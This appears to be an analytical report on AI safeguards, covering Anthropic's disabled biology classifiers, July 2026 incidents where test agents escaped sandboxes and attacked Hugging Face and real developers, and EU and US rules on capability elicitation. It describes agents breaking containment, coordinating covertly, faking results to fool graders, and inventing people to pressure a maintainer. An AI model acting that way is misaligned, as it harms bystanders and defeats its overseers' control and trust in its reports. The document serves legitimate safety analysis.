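That left the models' refusals, which presumably still worked, and the vendors' checks on the people they hired. Anthropic admits that many vendors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers its safeguards were supposed to stop. Such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, for instance testing the models for weaknesses. The accidental exemption covered five times as many people as the largest deliberate one, and they were vetted much less strictly.

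Anthropic still had transcripts of the conversations and used Claude Sonnet 5 to search them for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people were supposed to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen exercise transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served good or bad ends. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. The company reasons that serious help with a weapon takes weeks of repeated use, as the blog ai.rud.is explains in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

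The review is good evidence against widespread, obvious misuse, but weaker evidence against misuse by one careful person. Anthropic named a job attacking the models as a likely way for someone to gain access, yet its staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged transcripts (8%) from attack exercises. If ten of the 378 had come from someone with hostile aims, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 43% chance of missing all ten.

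Short conversations don't rule out sustained use either, because someone could have spread a project over many brief sessions. The 50,000 people averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, far more than the dozens that Anthropic thinks an attacker would need. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic defends keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days by arguing that the separate requests in a weapons project can look harmless until someone views them together. Judging each transcript separately would miss such a project.

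Anthropic has since raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". It also said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

### Why attacking the classifiers could not reveal the gap

Hackers and government testers measured how often the classifiers miss a harmful request when they are running. Whether a request gets through also depends on whether they are running at all. If the classifiers are off for a share s of requests and miss a share m of the rest, the share that gets past them is

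s + (1 − s)m

Suppose the classifiers are off for 1% of requests and miss 0.1% of the others, so that about 1.1% get through. If months of testing make the classifiers ten times more accurate, the figure falls only to 1.01%, and even perfect classifiers would leave it at 1%. For an attacker who has found a job on a feedback platform, the classifiers are off for 100% of requests, so their accuracy makes no difference.

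The bounty hackers tested a version of the model that Anthropic had set up for them with the classifiers on. Adding more hackers to that test would have revealed nothing about the feedback platforms.

Anthropic checked for this kind of fault by regularly sending identical test prompts through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, to make sure that the classifiers blocked the same content everywhere. But when it wrote the February report, it had not considered the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. One test prompt sent through them could have exposed the gap on the first day. In the same report, Anthropic said that it would treat a period with the classifiers down as somewhat worse than one with a universal jailbreak available, and that it expected such periods to be rare, although one had already lasted nine months.

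### What the layers share

The flag was what nuclear engineers call a common-cause failure. One setting controlled both blocking and logging, which look like separate protections because the log can reveal what the blocking misses.

A second incident on the feedback platforms also involved more than one layer, because access controls failed on a route that already had no blocking biological classifiers. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes. It found that nobody had taken the model's weights or customers' data.

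Layers can also depend on the same judgment about what counts as dangerous. Anthropic assumes that attackers want the kinds of help its refusals cover, and it chose bounty questions that its classifiers would normally block. If Anthropic has overlooked some route to a weapon, the refusals and classifiers may both miss questions about it, and the bounty would not reveal the omission.

The assumption that attackers need weeks of help affects several layers in the same way. It is why the bounty pays most for universal jailbreaks and part of why Anthropic found the August review reassuring. thezvi objects that an attacker may be stuck on one problem, in which case a single good answer could matter a great deal. Anthropic acknowledges this uncertainty. It also uses classifiers to try to block brief requests, but it is less confident that its safeguards would be enough if short interactions turned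 out to be dangerous.

The model that answers, the classifiers that check it and the model that searched the old transcripts are also all AI systems from one company. If one of them treats a request as ordinary research, the others may too. Anthropic reports that many of the jailbreaks it knows of exploit "overlapping weaknesses", so one fix may block several, including some that nobody has discovered. But one unfixed weakness can also let in many attacks that appear different.

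Theft of the weights would defeat nearly all the safeguards around the product at once, however many layers there were, because the thief would have the same freedom as someone who downloads an open-weight model. Anthropic's security for the weights is not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic said that a determined, well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of reaching the model's biological abilities without safeguards.

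Based on their comparison of alignment methods, Dung and Mai want researchers to ask which weaknesses a proposed protection shares with existing ones, and to favour protections that fail for different reasons. This advice also applies to filters against misuse.

By that standard, Anthropic's most visible addition in 2026 was of limited help. The company released Fable 5 with extra biology classifiers so broad that they sent almost every biology question to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company later narrowed the classifiers, which cut these diversions by about 85%, but that they still block professional work in fields such as virology. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. This margin helps when a classifier misjudges a request, but not where the classifiers don't run. Stricter checks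 on contractors would probably have done more about the 2025 gap, because the flag that turned off the classifiers would not have turned off those checks.

### What dependent layers still cost an attacker

Anthropic could fairly reply that layers don't have to be independent to be useful. Suppose an attacker needs 4 hours to find a way past the refusals and 10 hours to find a way past the classifiers. The attack takes 14 hours if each layer requires a different trick, and still takes 10 if one trick defeats both. Adding a layer doesn't make the attack easier, and the extra time gives Anthropic more chances to notice it.

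Layers can even fail together less often than independent ones would. The jailbreaks that fool the classifiers often seem to make the model's answers worse, so an attacker who gets past the classifiers may get little help from the model. This would hinder novices most, because they can't easily spot a bad answer. If further testing confirms the pattern, that would be good reason to think that multiplying failure rates sometimes overstates the danger.

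The reply works well for attackers who try to defeat the safeguards, but it fails for those who go around them. During the gap, someone could avoid the classifiers by applying for a job, however many hours the experts had needed to defeat them. Defeating the classifiers can also quickly become easier for everyone else once somebody shares a universal jailbreak or automates the search for one.

### Measuring dependence

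The chance that two layers, A and B, both fail is

P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

Treating two layers as independent means assuming that an attack that beats one is no more or less likely to beat the other. Testers can check this by trying the same attacks on each layer separately and then on both together. Suppose that, out of 1,000 attacks, 200 beat the model's refusals when those are tested alone, and 50 beat the classifiers when those are tested alone. If the layers were independent, about 10 attacks would beat both. If 40 do, the layers fail together four times as often as expected. If only 2 do, the combination is stronger than it would be if the layers were independent.

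CAISI and AISI could run this experiment, because Anthropic has already given them models with different amounts of protection, from none to the full set. Automated attacks should make it affordable.

This experiment would not have found the 2025 gap. To find it, Anthropic would have to list the settings, accounts and staff that can disable each layer, and look for any that can disable more than one. It could also send harmless test prompts through every route to its models, including internal ones, or switch off a classifier on purpose and time how long it takes anyone to notice.

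Past incidents also offer some evidence. On the feedback platforms, the blocking and the logging failed together, and the regular test prompts did not catch it. In the stolen key incident, the access controls failed where there were no classifiers. These are only two cases, and they probably exaggerate how often layers fail together, because risk reports are less likely to include incidents in which one layer fails and the others hold.

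## The July 2026 incidents: tests run with safeguards off

Anthropic accidentally left its biological classifiers off for contractors, but evaluators of hacking ability switch such filters off deliberately, to see what a model can do without them. In July 2026, models in two such tests, one at OpenAI and one at the AI Security Institute (AISI), attacked real organisations.

### From a benchmark to Hugging Face

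OpenAI was using ExploitGym, the benchmark of attacks on known software flaws, to estimate the maximum cyber capabilities of several models. Two of them took part in the incident. An internal research model, about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had no plan to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using with safeguards on, played a smaller part.

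Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct route to the internet. It could install software only through a package service that OpenAI hosted and many agents shared. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traces the incidents to this service. In May, during training, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note there asking other agents for it. Other agents noticed the note and began using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents were also using the service to reach the internet, and a month later they had administrator control of it. Their traffic crashed it on 4 July. OpenAI built a new one, which wiped the message board, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

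By the end of the next day, the agents again had both the board and an internet connection. On 10 July, one of them found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had exposed online. On 11 July, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories before losing access on 13 July.

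Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July, connected the two events the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

No human told the agents to do any of this. They were trying to pass the test, and by then most of them could produce the secret that counts as proof of success. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would check how they had got the secret, so they looked for a way to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked. The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

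### What METR counted and what it could see

OpenAI invited METR to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

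Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board. Of those already active on it when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, often after recognising that the attack was outside their task. A few refused. The 700 attackers were nearly all copies of one model reading the same messages, so their agreement is weaker evidence about AI models in general than 700 independent decisions would be.

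Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded most of the earlier misbehaviour in training and all of a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, although METR says the account omits nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. OpenAI had restricted access to the internal model after the incident, and METR could not query it.

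The biggest limitation was probably the amount of material. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of this material. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that the model had lied.

The counts are still fairly reliable. METR had a copy of the board, traced 100 random messages to their senders, and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. Its account of why the agents acted as they did depends much more on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading. METR did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, so the explanation of why they failed comes only from OpenAI.

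### An open connection at AISI

The agents at OpenAI had to break out to reach the open internet, but AISI gave its agents access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, with seven models and 122 runs. AISI wanted to imitate what a capable human attacker could do, so it allowed this access and had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

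In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that Mythos 5 mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because its searches returned coincidental matches. AISI found no resulting harm but concedes that some attempts failed only narrowly, because people were paying attention.

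Most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent, which left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so 9 in 43 is not the rate at which Mythos 5 attacks strangers. AISI also can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed similar behaviour on the same day as AISI. A few days earlier, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had reported that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 reviewed test runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment.

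Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, isn't comparable with AISI's 1 in 12, because AISI deliberately gave its agents a connection and Anthropic meant to give them none. Anthropic's rate may be lower largely because its models rarely came across an open connection.

### Which protections were off and which failed

The phrase "safeguards off" covers several things. Neither OpenAI nor AISI removed every protection, and some of the most important protections had never been in place.

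| Protection | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block hacking | Removed on purpose | Removed on purpose |
| Barrier to the internet | Failed | Removed on purpose |
| Barrier to the evaluator's other systems | Failed | Agents did not attack it |
| Live monitoring built for the test | Not running | Not in place |
| General security alerts | Worked, but staff let tests continue | Worked, and staff stopped the runs within an hour |
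| Models' own safety training | Left in place, but not enough | Left in place, but not enough |

OpenAI had a good reason to remove the classifiers. It later found that they would have flagged the agents' work on the ExploitGym tasks as unsafe, which would have ruined the test. It also ran the agents without its coding product's system prompt, which includes instructions to stay within bounds, and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen.

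With those safeguards off, safety depended mostly on isolation, and isolation depended heavily on the package service. Agents used flaws in the service to reach the internet, and they used the service to talk to one another. The service was supposed to prevent both, so this was another common-cause failure.

Monitoring is different because testers didn't need to give it up to measure ability. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning in many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding work, but it didn't use them on these tests. Watching a transcript doesn't lower a model's score unless the monitor wrongly interrupts an honest attempt, so leaving the tests unmonitored had no benefit.

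OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI studied this incident to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. The alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the response to earlier warnings suggests that no one would have.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that something had taken over the package service, but the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, and testing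 restarted two days later. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of these signs. An extra day's notice would have helped little if staff had handled warnings the same way.

AISI's staff reacted much faster once they had an alert. But the alert came three days after the first unsanctioned action, from general security software that detected unusual traffic leaving the system.

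### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

An agent with an impossible task can't succeed honestly, and OpenAI's agents rarely gave up. OpenAI found that they were more likely to join the board when they had more room to reason, and some had far more than any customer gets. METR adds that the subject of the test made things worse. An agent stuck on a software flaw will naturally try to download another version of the software or look for instructions online, and these attempts led the agents to the package service.

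AISI saw something similar. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible unless the agent went beyond its limits. But this can't be the full explanation, because agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

This complicates the advice that evaluators should keep raising the budget until scores stop improving. The hardest tasks and longest runs reveal the most about the limits of a model's ability, but they also give the model the most reason and time to look for a way out of the sandbox. If evaluators increase effort without improving containment, each test is riskier than the last, even with the same model and sandbox.

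### What permissive conditions are for

The case for permissive tests is still strong. Real attackers have internet access, and some of the groups that Anthropic caught had kept AI agents working for weeks. A model tested offline with a short time limit may look much less dangerous than it would when used by such attackers. AISI gave its agents internet access partly so they could download the tools they needed, as any attacker would.

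Unlike an attacker, an evaluator has to care whether the model hurts a bystander. But the filters, instructions and limits that evaluators remove to imitate an attacker are often the ones that would have contained the model. Anthropic wrote in its account of its own incidents that testing without safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

Some of these freedoms improve the measurement much more than others. Removing the classifiers is essential for a hacking test. Live internet access helps in some tests, but a stored copy of the web can provide documentation and software without putting anyone at risk. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that by October, OpenAI had concluded that its models didn't need the live internet for training or for "most evaluation". A stored copy can't react to an intruder as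 a live service would, so some tests will be less realistic.

The OpenAI incident provided some of the realism that benchmarks lack, because the agents faced a company with active defenders and still got deep into its systems. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* points out that Hugging Face detected, contained and stopped the attack. But METR found that a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running early on 12 July for reasons it could not establish, so we can't tell how well Hugging Face's defences would have coped with the whole group. The incident also doesn't show what one agent could do alone, since hundreds were sharing their discoveries.

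### What cheating does to the score

Cheating can make an ExploitGym score too high or too low.

The score can be too high because OpenAI's grader accepted any correct secret, and the agents had worked out how to generate the secrets from public information without exploiting anything. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30 to 40% of the tasks, or about 270 to 360, are impossible with the intended flaw. OpenAI's models had failed to produce an answer to only 198. If the creators are right, the models had given correct answers to at least 70 tasks that nobody can solve in the intended way. They may have solved some of these by exploiting other genuine flaws, which would still be evidence of hacking ability, but they may have cheated on others, and those answers would not be evidence of the ability OpenAI meant to measure.

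The score can be too low because agents that are cheating aren't working on the task. Some of OpenAI's agents took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the other agents. An evaluator can learn almost nothing from such a failed run about whether the model could have solved the task.

The runs also weren't independent, so the simple formulas for repeated attempts don't apply. One agent's discovery soon became available to hundreds of others through the message board, so a success late in the test might depend on work from many earlier runs.

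Evaluators would normally resolve this by reading the transcripts, but the agents tampered with those too. At least 96 of the transcripts that METR examined contained results an agent had faked. All the fakes METR found were small trials aimed at the automatic grader rather than at people, but METR can't rule out subtler fakes.

Good containment would have prevented much of this damage. Security work also protects the result of a test like ExploitGym, even though it usually seems to make tests less realistic.

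### A hundredfold drop with production settings

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the system prompt and scaffold that customers get, rather than the simpler prompts OpenAI uses for research models.

This supports OpenAI's argument that the agents' behaviour doesn't represent its products. It may be even more useful to evaluators, because OpenAI achieved the drop through instructions and the software around the model, without needing the classifiers. A tester could therefore keep the classifiers off and still tell the agent where it may not go. AISI had not told its agents to stay away from outsiders, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

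Such instructions might make a model more cautious and lower its score on legitimate tasks. Evaluators can check for this by running tasks that models are known to solve, once with the instructions and once without.

Even a hundredfold reduction in the escape rate would not be enough by itself. If 1 in 1,000 agents breaks out under research settings, a developer running 20,000 of them should expect 20 escapes. With production settings it should expect 0.2, which still leaves about an 18% chance of at least one. That risk matters because in July, discoveries by a few agents were enough to bring in hundreds of others.

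The finding also does not apply to an attacker who has the model's weights, because that attacker can write a different system prompt. It makes accidents during testing less likely but does not reduce the model's potential for misuse.

### New rules for tests

OpenAI's main security lesson was that every objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls", so that an agent must defeat all of them at once. It stopped ExploitGym, removed the package service from its test environment and moved high-risk work into stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation. Any test that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol must now include monitoring of the model's reasoning. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Under that rule, the on-call staff in June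 would have needed a reason to let the run continue. OpenAI is also training models to recognise a broken task and stop.

AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access. It is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, along with live monitoring that can block an action and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one defence, the configuration of the test environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new practices for the company's own cyber tests and for outsiders who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, these tests have no internet access, and evaluators have to verify this before each one. They should first ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that the task is solvable and use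 a live monitor that ends any run that goes out of bounds.

Anthropic wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming there is no connection. In its own incidents, that false claim encouraged Claude to treat real companies as part of a simulation. If a test does need the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluators to check whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes beyond its agreed targets.

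On 20 September, soon after OpenAI introduced its new controls, an agent in a training run found a gap in the filtering of its network traffic and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The harm was trivial compared with that of the July incidents, but OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the run also failed to stop automatically. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set for its most severe alerts. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models and added blocking at two independent layers.

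In October, OpenAI said it would train its most advanced models without live internet access until better safeguards justified a change. It had already cut most connections after July, keeping a few for purposes such as logging and authentication. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI then had AI agents attack the remaining services, and they found flaws in almost all of them. Engadget reports that the agents also escaped from the virtual machines meant to contain them and found a way to signal to one another through a shared processor. OpenAI has fixed the flaws it found, but software isolation cannot fully separate agents that share a processor.

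InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued before the October announcement that disconnecting the data centres completely would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the safety benefits would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. OpenAI chose a less burdensome arrangement that cuts off the models but leaves the researchers connected, so its safety still depends on finding the remaining paths between the two before an agent does.

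## The European Code of Practice: whose effort a test must match

OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic wrote their new testing rules for themselves and can rewrite them at any time. The European Union has tried to turn some of the same assumptions into rules that a regulator can check. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers how hard a developer must try to draw out a model's abilities, which attackers it should consider, and how much room it should leave for error. The chapter puts almost no numbers on these, so developers still make most of the important choices.

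### A voluntary code and a binding law

The Code is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act puts extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who led the Code's drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations.

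The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool. A company can decline to sign and show that it complies with the Act in some other way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A company that signs accepts that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

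Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the requests on safety covered, among other things, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* interprets the requests as a sign that the office now expects developers to have their documentation ready.

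The July incidents raised the question of whether the Act covers tests. Some legal experts argue that it applies only to models on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the official is right, poor containment can bring a private test under the Act. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, although a spokesperson confirmed only that it had asked them for information.

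### What a test has to match

Developers who sign the Code must use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their methods must "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for instance by sandbagging. The Code suggests adjusting the model's prompts, tools, scaffold and computation limit, and training it further. Further training is probably the most useful of these against sandbagging, because in AISI's auditing game it restored hidden performance that prompting had missed.

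At a minimum, developers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the danger in question, and their tests must match the way people will use the model. If a developer is even considering a product that gives the model a web browser and a command line, its tests should include both.

The Code defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, which it defines as what developers of such models accept among themselves. A developer therefore can't defend a weak test by showing that its competitors' tests are just as weak. The standard also rises over time. Developers have to update their report to the AI Office if better evaluation methods, new tools or more computation seriously undermine their case that the risk is acceptable. For their most capable models, they normally have to update the report at least every six months.

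The requirement to match misuse actors doesn't help with every danger, though. The Code names four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Loss of control may involve no attacker whose effort a test could match. In that case, the developer has only the general duty to minimise under-elicitation and deception, plus the requirement to match expected use.

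### The developer chooses the attacker

A misuse actor is relevant if it appears in one of the developer's "systemic risk scenarios", and the Code requires only that these be "appropriate", including in their number and level of detail. This gives the developer a lot of control over the result. If Larch's developer writes a scenario about five criminals with $10,000 and a public scaffold, a test that matches them produces 18 successful break-ins out of 100. If the scenario is about a group that steals the weights and spends months on the attack, a matching test produces closer to 60.

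The developer must base its assumed attacker on evidence from sources such as incident databases, expert interviews and market analyses, and must take account of what it learns from monitoring its own models. Anthropic has reported on groups that built their own scaffolds and ran agents around the clock, so a developer that still assumed an unskilled attacker in cybersecurity would have trouble defending its scenario as appropriate.

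The Code requires an acceptable result for each danger and overall, but it also leaves the developer to decide how to combine several scenarios for the same danger. Suppose Larch's developer thinks there is a 90% chance that serious attackers resemble the five criminals and a 10% chance that they have the weights. The average is 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 60, or about 22 successes, which is below the developer's limit of 30 for release, even though the second scenario alone gives 60.

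The Code does put numbers on an attacker in its section on protecting a model's weights from theft. It defines an outside attacker without state backing as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who already have major attack infrastructure in place and spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

This attacker is a useful comparison, though the elicitation rules contain no instruction to use it. At the $85 AISI paid per run on its cyber ranges, $1 million would buy nearly 11,800 runs. If the group spent only a tenth of that on computation, it could still afford more than 1,100 runs, while AISI usually does ten.

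### Margins and outside testers

The Code also requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for three possibilities: the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have under-elicited its capabilities, and people may find ways to get around or switch off its safeguards.

Again, the size only has to be "appropriate". In the earlier example, the developer had to act at a score of 46, with no allowance for better elicitation. If it expects better elicitation to add 2 points, it has to act at 44. If it expects 15 points, it has to act at 31. A model that scores 40 would pass in the first case and fail in the second, and both developers could claim to have followed the Code.

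The Code is even vaguer about how many protections developers should assume will fail together. Neither the margin nor the rule on testing safeguards gives a number, whereas the single-failure criterion for reactors does. Developers must consider whether someone could circumvent, deactivate or subvert their safeguards, which would cover a setting like the one that turned off Anthropic's classifiers and their log. They must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, so the AI Office can at least see how much of the case for safety depends on the safeguards.

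The Code's rules on access for evaluators are more concrete. Where appropriate, both internal and outside evaluators should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, along with its written reasoning and internal activity. They also need enough computing budget for long runs and repeats, and engineers to fix bugs and refusals that lower the scores. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. For gpt-oss, OpenAI accepted only the recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days.

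If a developer can't find a qualified outside evaluator despite an early search, it may go ahead without one, but it must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty. After release, it must give outside evaluators free access to the strongest version of the model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

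A model is exempt from these outside evaluations if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks and have no known difference that would materially increase the risk. Any model released before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference, provided the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The exemption avoids a lot of needless testing of minor models. However, it has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with rival models it hadn't retrained, because a lightweight benchmark is unlikely to show what retraining could add. The Code calls for a wide margin here too.

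### What four companies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' safety policies in December 2025. One of its questions, very close to the Code's, was whether each company had justified its elicitation methods as a match for the people who might misuse its models. On that question, OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five companies zero. The paper criticised Anthropic and Microsoft for accepting the need to match realistic attackers "without quantitative specifics".

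OpenAI earned its score by describing several elicitation strategies in detail. Its policy names a novice as the user for the High threshold in biology, and its evaluators measure ability separately from safeguards, using the best available scaffolds. OpenAI's researchers assumed the seven-figure computing budget in the gpt-oss study specifically for that release. The policy is weaker than the Code on deception. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that sandbagging is only a "Research Category", OpenAI's label for possible dangers that don't yet meet its criteria for tracking.

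Anthropic's score was for version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it applied to Opus 4. That version required researchers with a realistic attacker's resources to test a model that didn't refuse requests. For known chemical and biological weapons, version 3.4 (2026) still assumes people with a basic technical background. For novel weapons, its example is a programme with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from top universities. This is a real improvement on "realistic", but it describes who would use the model rather than how much they would spend on eliciting its capabilities. Anthropic adds that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold.

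A written promise also doesn't guarantee a good test. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies' practice with the Code's elicitation rule. It noted that Anthropic had reported flexible token limits in its cyber tests and results over five attempts in its weapons tests.

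Microsoft accepts that its tests should match a realistic attacker and lists some methods, but it gives no figures for the attacker's resources. It promises to evaluate a model again once safeguards are in place, which implies that the first round happens without them.

Google DeepMind was not among the three companies that the scoring singled out for elicitation, but it scored highest, at 50%, for tracking changes outside the model. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. This tracking matters because attackers can afford more elicitation as prices fall. Google DeepMind is more specific about theft than about misuse. It ties its security requirements to RAND's levels, which rank attackers by strength, but describes its capability thresholds only as points of "heightened risk of severe harm".

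### What the American states require

According to GovAI, company policies like these were a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's rules. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including from models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

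New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

These laws mainly require developers to have and publish a framework, which lets each developer decide which attacker to assume and how much effort to put into elicitation. They may even reward vagueness. A company that promises to spend $1 million imitating an attacker and then spends $600,000 has broken its own framework. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate" elicitation. The Illinois audits will have the same problem, because an auditor can't compare spending with a budget that the developer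 never stated.

Companies have responded with legal documents separate from their main policies. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that explains how its practices line up with California's law and the EU Code. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements outside its main policy.

### A realistic attacker or the worst case

The Code combines two standards that can conflict. Evaluators can reach the point where their effort matches an attacker's, but there is no obvious point at which they have done enough to minimise under-elicitation.

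The attacker standard is easier to enforce. A regulator can give a team the stated budget, time and access and see whether it gets more out of the model than the developer did. The AI Office could run this check under its power to evaluate models itself. But the result is only as reliable as the description of the attacker, which has to be based partly on reports about attackers who were caught.

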